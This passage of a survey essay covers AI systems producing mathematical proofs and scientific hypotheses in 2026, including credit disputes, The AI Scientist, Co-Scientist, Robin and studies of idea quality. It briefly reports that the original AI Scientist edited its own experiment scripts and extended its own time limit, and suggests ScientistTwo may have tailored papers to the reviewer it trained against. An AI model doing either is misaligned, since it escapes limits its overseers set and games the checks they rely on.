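Complexity theorists, who study how much time computation takes, went through the same process that autumn. Their *exponential-time hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for $n$ yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c>0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found a method in which the main factor is

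$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

As $n$ grows, the exponent here becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$, though very slowly, so no fixed $c$ can work. Anthropic released its own refutation shortly afterwards. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that gave up the best possible bounds for a clearer argument. Within about a month there was also an elementary refutation, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass titled it *Counting from geographic information retrieval*, after a field concerned with searching for things by location, so at least part of the argument can be related to work that had nothing to do with the hypothesis.

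The two companies also released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. This is an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. It says that a quantity called the permanent, unlike the similar-looking determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds on the number of operations for an $n\times n$ matrix:

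$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)}\qquad\text{OpenAI: } e^{\Omega(\log^{5/4} n)}$$

Both are more than polynomial and less than exponential, and Anthropic's is the stronger.

Two systems can reach the same theorem at almost the same time and still each have had an idea, just as Newton and Leibniz are both credited with the ideas behind calculus. It may also be partly true that the answer was already implicit in the literature, where any strong enough reader could find it.

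### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August theorem, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after working on it with Claude. He released it only in Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts its length at 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Nobody has yet shortened it to a few pages. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's own checker. He also ran the parts the theorems depend on through a second, independently written checker. He found no errors.

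The proof is correct, but people do not yet understand it. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still left 13 hypotheses unproved, so readers had to rely on the Lean code for those.

Some of the argument's origins are still clear. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints part of Alpöge's announcement, which calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov. Stepanov had dealt with a version of the hypothesis for *function fields*, systems that use something like polynomials in place of whole numbers. His argument uses *multiplicity*, the number of times a polynomial counts as zero at a point. For example, $x^2$ counts as zero twice at $x=0$. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's timeline begins with a determinant, also based on Stepanov's work,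 that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. One company's AI-generated mathematics was therefore used in another's within six weeks.

Alpöge directed much more of this work than Sumner had directed in August. He says he had them combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One of Claude's suggestions was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of function into another, that would be $\sqrt{X}$ steps long when adding up $X$ terms. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. The approach came from both Alpöge and Claude, so it would be misleading to say that Claude proved the hypothesis by itself.

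### Missing credit

AI companies have sometimes called an answer new when it already existed. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) recounts that the model had found existing answers online. That Christmas, Barreto posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model without human help. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977.

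Later disputes have been about the ideas used in results that are themselves new. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results that Astra had produced for a total of $2,000 in computing. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can pack in a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the result's central argument had first appeared in a 2016 paper he co-wrote. A complaint on his university's website, *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, adds that a simple Google search returned a 2016 paper first.

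Another of the ten settled whether every *group* (a set of objects that combine according to certain rules) is *sofic*, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra found a group that is not sofic. The key step in the argument combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned by the result at first, but thought it less novel once he had read it as he would read a human's paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

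The sphere-packing argument came from one source, or at least matches one, so Astra did not originate it, even if it was the first to get the better estimate. The group theory step is original because it combined two papers in a way nobody had before. The papers reporting these two results needed better citations. OpenAI also overstated both results by saying the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and it later changed that wording.

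Physicists had a similar dispute over a proof that OpenAI released in October. The proof shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

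The most bitter dispute is over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI announced that AI agents had found a *singularity*, a case in which the equations break down. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI mathematicians. According to Scientific American, the agents used an approach called "forcing" that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Alpöge for almost a year, also with heavy use of AI. As the programmer Simon Willison summarizes it, the two heard that OpenAI knew about their work, got in touch, and learned that a team there was using a similar approach.

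The agents may have arrived at forcing on their own, from published papers, or people at OpenAI may have pointed them to it. In either case, the agents would not have invented the approach, and the finished proof would look much the same. In the second case, though, a person would have made one of the five choices.

### Recombination or new ideas

Scientific American concluded from the group theory result that the model works by patiently assembling puzzle pieces rather than by making any "profound intellectual leap". But Arul Shankar, a number theorist at Toronto, concluded from the unit distance proof that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" (quoted in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026).

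Shankar and the sceptics disagree less about the facts than about what to call them. Shankar could accept that every technique in the unit distance proof was old, and a sceptic could accept that nobody had thought of combining them for this purpose. Claude's August theorem also combines existing ideas, but Turing's reply to Lovelace, that original human work may itself grow out of what people were taught, applies equally to the human papers the theorem drew on.

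The sceptics' view does not easily explain cases in which the existing literature was misleading. For 60 years mathematicians worked on another Erdős problem, number 1196, using the probability theory in which he had framed it. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and the model used a different approach to produce a proof of less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, thought the proof elegant enough for "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the perfect proofs.

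Mathematicians had wanted to know since 1947 whether the six-dimensional sphere has a *complex structure*, roughly a consistent way to label its points with triples of complex numbers. An influential 1996 paper claimed that it could not. In August 2026 Alpöge, using Claude, found that it does, and an OpenAI researcher has since proved a version of the statement formally. This result is even harder to explain as the work of a system that only reassembles what it has read, because such a system might have been expected to repeat the 1996 paper's claim.

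Persistence still explains much of the result. Claude needed hundreds of failed ideas and 30 fruitless subagents before it had a theorem, and few mathematicians would spend their time that way. But these failures are part of how Claude came to have the idea. They don't show that it had none, just as the many tries evolution took don't show that it failed to produce the eye.

These systems have not clearly created a new theory with concepts that mathematicians go on to use. In May 2026 François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at AxiomMath, said that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". Many mathematicians had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require a new kind of mathematics. The proof may contain some, but Williams thinks it is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet. In Boden's terms, there is now strong evidence of combinational and exploratory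 creativity, but the evidence of transformational creativity is still weak.

### What people still chose

People chose the starting question in every case here, and often did careful work to make it answerable. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge disproved with Claude during the World Cup final in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The Erdős problems were scattered over more than 1,000 papers until Thomas Bloom of Manchester began collecting them on a website in 2023. Some were ambiguous, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Companies then used his list to test their models. The one clear case of an AI changing the target itself was Claude's in August, and it started from a question Sumner had set.

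AI systems now mostly choose the approach and produce the candidate proof. People helped choose the approach for the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps for Navier–Stokes, but not in the zeta-function case and probably not for most of the October results.

Lean can establish whether a proof is correct, provided that somebody has confirmed that the theorem in the code is the one people meant. Rubinstein's check includes an explanation of the five theorems for this reason. People decide whether a result matters, whether it is new and whom it should credit, and most of the mistakes described above were about novelty and credit. Bloom worries about a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked but no human has read.

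People also decide whose name goes on a result. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of the original unit distance proof. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) names Claude in its references as the author of Anthropic's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. Nick Fischer put his own name on *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), though he describes the result as "almost entirely due to AI". He got it in a long chat with one model and refined it with another, giving both very little input, but he takes full responsibility for the paper's contents.

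## Hypotheses and experiments in the empirical sciences

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but a drug meant to prevent blindness has to be tested on cells, then on animals and people, and any of these tests can mislead. AI systems have now proposed hypotheses in biology, physics and computer science, and how much credit these deserve depends on who tested them and how.

### Adam, the robot scientist

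Ross King and his colleagues built a machine called Adam in the 2000s to find out what individual genes do in yeast. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Adam stored existing knowledge about yeast as statements in formal logic and used them to form competing hypotheses. It then chose an experiment to distinguish between them, ran it with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

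Choosing the experiment well saves a lot of work. Suppose one of four genes is responsible for a function in the cell, and each is equally likely to be the one. An experiment that checks one gene leaves three candidates three times out of four, and 2.5 on average. An experiment that separates two of the genes from the other two always leaves two candidates.

People chose yeast genes as Adam's subject and supplied its background knowledge and equipment. They also chose the logical language, which limited the hypotheses Adam could express. It could propose that a particular gene was responsible for something, but not that biologists had the wrong idea of what a gene is. King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5, and Adam seems to belong at level 3, where a system runs its own cycle of experiments on a question that people have set.

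Later robots could do more experiments, but still far fewer than FunSearch's million programs. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), one mobile robotic chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about one every 17 minutes, and made a light-driven catalyst six times better.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, studies machine learning, where experiments usually run on a computer, so it needs no robots. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases of its work.

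In the first phase, a user names a subfield, and a language model builds up an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it. The system then searches the web and a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.

In the second phase, the system runs the experiments. One version starts from working code that people provide and follows its plan in order. The other writes all its own code and tries many variants, carrying the best one forward through four stages. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, carries out the main research plan, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter (an *ablation* study). After each experiment, the system writes notes in the style of a lab journal. Dharna and colleagues report that the original 2024 system also edited the scripts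 that ran its experiments and changed its own time limit.

In the third phase the system turns its notes and plots into a paper, filling in a blank conference template section by section. It searches for related work in 20 rounds and writes a justification for each citation.

In the last phase, an Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They measured its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that it accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. On papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen in training, it scored 66%. Human reviewers had scored the same in a similar exercise at another conference.

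However, the human reviewers accepted only 17% of the papers they should have rejected, while the Automated Reviewer accepted 52%. It made up for this by rejecting far fewer good papers, but its leniency makes it a poor verifier for a system that can produce hundreds of papers a week.

Yamada and colleagues therefore also had human reviewers assess the system's papers. With the organisers' permission, they submitted three to an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning, which welcomed negative results. They gave the system the workshop's broad theme and let it produce ideas, experiments and papers. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three, but did not edit them. They checked that each paper fitted the theme and was formatted correctly, and that its code ran and did what the paper described. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review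 came from an AI, but not which ones.

One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. That put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any paper that passed. The other two did not qualify for acceptance.

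The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary papers each had a 70% chance, independently of one another, the chance of at least one getting in would be

$$1-0.3^3\approx 97\%$$

One success in three is therefore no evidence that the system's papers are as good as the usual submission, and only weak evidence that they are worse, since three ordinary papers would do no better about 22% of the time. The result does show that a paper no human had edited could pass blind review at this level. The team's researchers also read the three papers and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

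Because people did the filtering, they made part of the judgement about which ideas were good. Yamada and colleagues defend the filtering by arguing that the system would have written the same three papers without it, along with others and at greater cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find those three among the rest.

### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

A single workshop paper cannot show whether AI ideas are generally better or worse than human ones. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University ran a much larger comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea on one of seven topics, and a language model generated ideas on the same topics. A model then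 rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that the prose would not reveal their source, and 79 experts rated them blind.

In a study by Si and colleagues, experts gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility. When the model produced 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

These scores measured how promising an idea looked before anyone had carried it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than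 for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

The novelty score may have dropped because a vague proposal can sound original, while a reviewer who sees the finished experiment can tell how much of the idea was new. The first study on its own would have been misleading. The second is limited because it covered only 43 small projects, but it measures something much closer to what people want from a research idea.

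Both studies used models that are now old. Later systems can run experiments themselves and drop ideas that fail, but expert guidance still seems to help them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a system that stops between hypotheses so that a scientist can select, edit or replace the next one. Working alone, it built a model for classifying variable stars that beat those experts had made by hand. It did better at predicting the effects of changes to proteins when an expert steered it than when it ran autonomously.

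### Quantum experiments from a program

In physics, theory can sometimes predict what an experiment will do so reliably that a program can test its designs by calculation. Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, used this in a program called Melvin, which he and his colleagues described in *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments* (2016). They wanted to put three particles of light into a state of the form

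$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(|000\rangle+|111\rangle+|222\rangle\right)$$

Each particle can give the result 0, 1 or 2, and measuring any one of them in the right way reveals what the other two will give. The physicists knew exactly what they wanted to produce but could not work out which arrangement of equipment would produce it.

Melvin combined standard optical components, such as mirrors, beam splitters and holograms, more or less at random. It calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce and compared it with the target. When an arrangement was useful, the program simplified it and added it to the stock of components, so later designs could build on earlier ones. Melvin found a workable design, and in 2018 Krenn and other physicists in Vienna reported building an experiment of this kind and producing the target state.

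People set the question and ran the test, while the program chose the arrangement. The program needed a good verifier, as FunSearch did, but it did not need a language model or knowledge of the literature. The laboratory mattered less to the search than it does in biology. The physicists already had good reason, from quantum theory, to expect the design to work, so the experiment mainly showed that they could build it.

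### Google's Co-Scientist

No theory predicts so well what a drug will do to a cancer cell. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system of agents, all based on Google's Gemini language models, that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One agent generates hypotheses, others criticise them and check them against published work, and another rewrites the better ones. Hypotheses also compete in pairs in a tournament, which gives each one an *Elo rating*, the kind of score that chess players have. Under the usual formula, a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

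$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose the longer the system worked. But a language model decides which hypothesis wins each match, so higher ratings show that the hypotheses became more convincing to a language model, not necessarily closer to the truth. Experts also ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 problems, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but ranking at random would give each system an average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

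The laboratory tests are more informative. In the main one, researchers asked Co-Scientist which of 2,300 approved drugs might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of the 30 highest-ranked suggestions to test, and three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. A clinical trial had already tested the most potent, binimetinib, against this disease and found that it did little on its own for heavily treated patients with a particular mutation. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier, in untreated patients. But when the researchers later asked which patients might suit the drug, it picked frail and heavily treated ones, because binimetinib avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines. That may be a sensible point about drug interactions, but the trial's disappointing results came from similar patients.

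The researchers then asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory, and gave it no expert feedback. Experts chose the top three, and one of these drugs, KIRA6, had a strong effect. Scientists had already considered targeting the protein that KIRA6 blocks in this cancer, but they had not considered this drug, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel. The table gives the concentration that halved growth in each type of cell, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell.

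| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Not leukaemia (control) | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the first line, where KIRA6 was 18 times as potent as in the control cells. In HL-60 and MOLM-13, though, it was less potent than in the control cells, so a dose high enough to stop the cancer would have harmed the control cells first. KIRA6 may suit one form of the disease, but the result is little evidence that it would suit the others.

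Half of the eight single drugs worked in cells. That rate is hard to judge because there was no matching set of drugs that the specialists had picked without Co-Scientist.

A separate study used the system to look for treatments for liver scarring. Experts chose three of its hypotheses about proteins that control how genes are switched on and off. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, reports that two of the three drugs the system recommended reduced scarring in miniature livers grown in the laboratory. One was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a type of cancer.

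The last test concerned pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes between species of bacteria. Researchers had already found out how these pieces spread so widely, but had not yet published the answer, when they asked Co-Scientist the same question. In two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the pieces attach themselves to the tails of different viruses. In Boden's terms, this idea was new to the system but not new in history. The system also had an advantage that working scientists rarely have, because people already knew that the question had a good answer.

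In every case, people set the goals, chose which hypotheses to test and did all the laboratory work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore treats proposing, executing and validating as separate responsibilities. It counts the leukaemia experiments as evidence for the hypotheses but not as autonomous experimentation.

### Robin and dry macular degeneration

Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also interprets the results and uses them to propose the next round of experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease as input, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

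1. Robin read 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and ranked ways of testing drugs against each. It settled on helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis.
2. It reviewed about 400 more papers, suggested 30 existing drugs and ranked them.
3. Researchers tested the top five on cells. Robin analysed the data and found that one, called Y-27632, increased phagocytosis.
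4. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug affected. Researchers did so, and Robin's analysis showed a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.
5. Robin proposed more drugs, and researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which works in a similar way to Y-27632 and which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, another eye disease.

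The AI system Robin chose the strategy, the drugs and the follow-up experiment, which is most of what a biologist would think of as the ideas. But Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) go a little too far when they call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven" in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. FutureHouse chose the disease, and its researchers replaced the material that Robin had proposed for the cells to swallow with fluorescent beads, because the beads were available. Robin's data analysis also relied heavily on prompts that specialists had carefully written.

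The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in untreated cells, but a human analysis of the experiment put it at 1.75 times. Analysts must choose which cells to count and which signals to treat as noise, and these choices can greatly change the result. Robin can run ten separate analyses and look for a consensus, but all ten may contain the same mistake.

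Robin's proposal to treat dry macular degeneration with ripasudil was a fairly small step from published work. Researchers had already suggested drugs of the same type for the "wet" form of the disease, and one paper that Robin found had shown Y-27632 improving phagocytosis in this kind of cell. The idea was only just original, because nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form. Robin's makers admitted that it was not a "move-37" moment, as The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports, and one of them was pleased that people found the idea obvious in retrospect.

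The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 added Robin's proposal that an experimental drug, KL001, would increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. To FutureHouse's knowledge, nobody had suggested that mechanism before or given KL001 to a person. Both drugs worked in the laboratory, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026). FutureHouse wrote in its update that the tests included cells from human donors.

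This is probably the strongest laboratory-confirmed result of 2026 for a machine-generated hypothesis. KIRA6 had a stronger effect in one type of cell, but Robin's work went through two rounds, with the first shaping the second, and KL001 involves a mechanism that seems to be new. However, all of the evidence comes from cells in dishes, and neither drug has yet been shown to save anyone's sight in these experiments.

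### Has any machine done the whole job?

In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a July 2026 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues found no verified case of an agent making a truly new discovery and confirming it by experiment from start to finish. They point out that each of the best-known efforts lacks something different. Robin reasons on its own but needs people to run its experiments. The AI Scientist completes the whole cycle, but only on a computer. Robotic systems that make new materials come closest to completing the cycle physically, but critics have disputed how new the materials are. In one prominent case, the researchers published a correction explaining that "novel" had meant new to their prediction platform, not new to science. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data.

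King would presumably offer Adam as a counterexample, since it formed hypotheses and its robots tested them. Adam ran the whole cycle, but its builders had chosen the question and specified the type of hypotheses it used. King's disagreement with Ferreira da Silva and colleagues is largely about whether "from start to finish" includes choosing the question.

Robots that can run experiments may still depend on people to set their tasks. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes ChemAgents, a system that physically carried out six multistep chemistry tasks and a seventh in a new laboratory, all prescribed by people. In the Virtual Lab, language-model agents held simulated meetings and designed small antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes COVID-19. Some of the proteins worked, but a person set the agenda, chose the software tools and ran the tests.

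### What published papers leave out

Robots might soon take over laboratory work, which would leave coming up with ideas as the remaining obstacle. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that more computing power and better software around the models will not be enough for autonomous discovery, because the problem is how companies train the models. They limit the argument to the natural sciences and accept that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, where a proof checker can check a result within seconds.

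Bisht and colleagues first argue that language models learn from published papers, which omit much of what scientists know. Some of this is *tacit knowledge*, which people have but rarely write down. Their example is solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. Experienced researchers know which recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products and which impressive measurements come from the shape of the sample. Papers also leave out many failures. Several laboratories may give up on the same material without publishing anything, so a model trained on every paper may still recommend it.

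The best evidence that failures matter comes from a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, cited by Bisht and colleagues. A model trained on unpublished records of failed chemical reactions chose better conditions for making a family of crystals than experienced chemists did. This supports the view that the lack of negative results is a problem, but it also shows that the problem can be fixed where someone has kept records. A system with its own laboratory would collect failures as it ran experiments. Robin already learns from drugs that don't work, though only from the few that its researchers test. Gottweis and colleagues also list the lack of negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations.

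Bisht and colleagues add that training on published work biases a model against ideas that contradict it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted theory. He was right, and won a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. They may be right, but many of Shechtman's human colleagues also rejected it for years. Claude helped find a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, contradicting an influential paper, so a model can sometimes go against the literature, at least in mathematics, where a proof can settle the matter.

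Bisht and colleagues also doubt the tests that make AI scientists look ready. Most benchmarks reward one correct answer, whereas a real investigation takes months and changes direction. Models can also pass some benchmarks for the wrong reasons, and have achieved top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. In a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs, and revised a belief after evidence refuted it in only 26% of cases. The choice of underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, and the surrounding software only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues argue from this that better software is unlikely to fix the problem, but the result doesn't rule out that better models might.

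### Twelve models with similar ideas

Late in a language model's training, companies usually adjust it to people's preferences between answers. In the third part of their argument, Bisht and colleagues claim that this reduces variety by pushing models towards what most people already find familiar, which makes them less suited to finding new hypotheses.

To see whether models converge, researchers tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 materials papers and 52 biology papers. In one task, each model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the models should agree. In the other, each model read the full paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it, where variety is welcome. Each model did both tasks ten times for every paper.

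The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared answers by *cosine similarity*:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. For the new hypotheses about materials, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different providers' models averaged 0.64. For biology, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69. Switching to another company's model therefore added only a little variety.

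A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses would score 1, and ten unrelated ones would score 10. Drawing ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of a single model raised the score only from 2.9 to 3.6 for materials and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology.

The experiment shows that the models resemble each other, but it didn't compare them with people, so it doesn't show that they are less varied than scientists. Ten biologists who read the same paper might also suggest overlapping follow-ups, and any two ideas for extending one paper will share much of their subject and vocabulary. Bisht and colleagues recognise that the results don't identify the cause, calling them "consistent with" an effect of preference training. Similar training data could produce the same pattern.

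They address the objection that human scientists are also biased and conformist. They answer that science corrects individuals through replication, criticism and rivalry, and that a second AI will not provide the same correction if it thinks like the first. The convergence figures support this fairly well. The argument supports having people or experiments check AI hypotheses, and is perhaps a weaker argument against letting AI propose them.

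### Papers that only machines have judged

Newer systems do better on some of these points. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a machine-learning problem from a published paper and tries to beat the paper's method. The system lists the method's limitations, proposes ideas, tests each one on a small part of the data and then on all of it, and uses records of its failures to develop better ideas. It also runs ablation studies and extra experiments in response to criticism from an AI reviewer. Bisht and colleagues find this kind of sustained investigation missing from most benchmarks.

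Nam and colleagues took 107 problems from papers accepted at leading conferences. ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of them, by an average of 25.2%. The median gain was 7.7%, so a few very large improvements raised the average. These gains come from running code on data, which makes them the most solid part of the evidence.

The main evidence for the papers' quality comes from two AI reviewers. ScholarPeer would have accepted 91.9% of them, but ScientistTwo had used ScholarPeer's comments to improve its drafts. Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had played no part in the system's development, would have accepted 72.1%. It would have accepted 96.9% of a group of human-written papers that one conference had singled out for special attention, compared with 69.4% of the papers ScientistTwo wrote on the same problems.

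On those problems, Nam and colleagues also recorded how the acceptance rates changed with each round of simulated review.

| Rounds of review | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford Agentic Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round raised the rate for both reviewers, so it probably made the papers better. The second raised the rate for ScholarPeer again, but the rate for the independent reviewer fell slightly. That fall may be chance, but it would also be expected if the system had begun to tailor its papers to ScholarPeer. The Stanford studies found that even human experts overrated AI ideas until someone carried them out. ScientistTwo does carry out its ideas, but human experts have not yet reviewed its papers blind, as they did with three papers by The AI Scientist.

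The system's results also do not advance the argument about tacit knowledge, because all its experiments ran on computers, where a failed attempt leaves a complete log and nobody needs to know which supplier's chemicals are unreliable. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine, because each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

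## Whether AI systems can choose questions worth asking

Nobody has a test for whether a question was worth asking, whereas a laboratory test, even a slow and costly one, can show that a hypothesis is wrong. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is deep or dull.

In nearly all the work described so far, a person chose the question before the AI system started. Claude did change its own target from the Riemann hypothesis to the share of zeros on the critical line, but mathematicians had been trying to raise that share for decades. To test whether an AI system can pick a good question without such help, researchers first need a way to tell good questions from bad ones.

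### Judging a question without a verifier

One substitute for a verifier is to wait and see what other scientists do with the work. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test called TastyBench, which ranks papers by *citation velocity*, the rate at which they gain citations. If $C$ is the number of citations a paper has received by time $t$, its velocity is

$$V(t)=\frac{dC}{dt}$$

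The test's makers like this measure because it favours improvements that many other researchers can use quickly. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to questions whose answers take a long time to prove useful. Montgomery's techniques, for example, were 53 years old when Claude used them in its August theorem. Using reinforcement learning to train a model to choose questions would be very hard if it took that long to get a score.

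Expert opinion is quicker, but experts disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a Claude model had written. Before the researchers discussed them, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when tossing coins would give about 50%. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

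$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.53,\qquad q\approx 0.62$$

On these assumptions, an experienced researcher picks the better proposal about five times in eight, so the researcher's judgment is a weak verifier of which proposal is better. It can't verify this at all if no proposal is really better.

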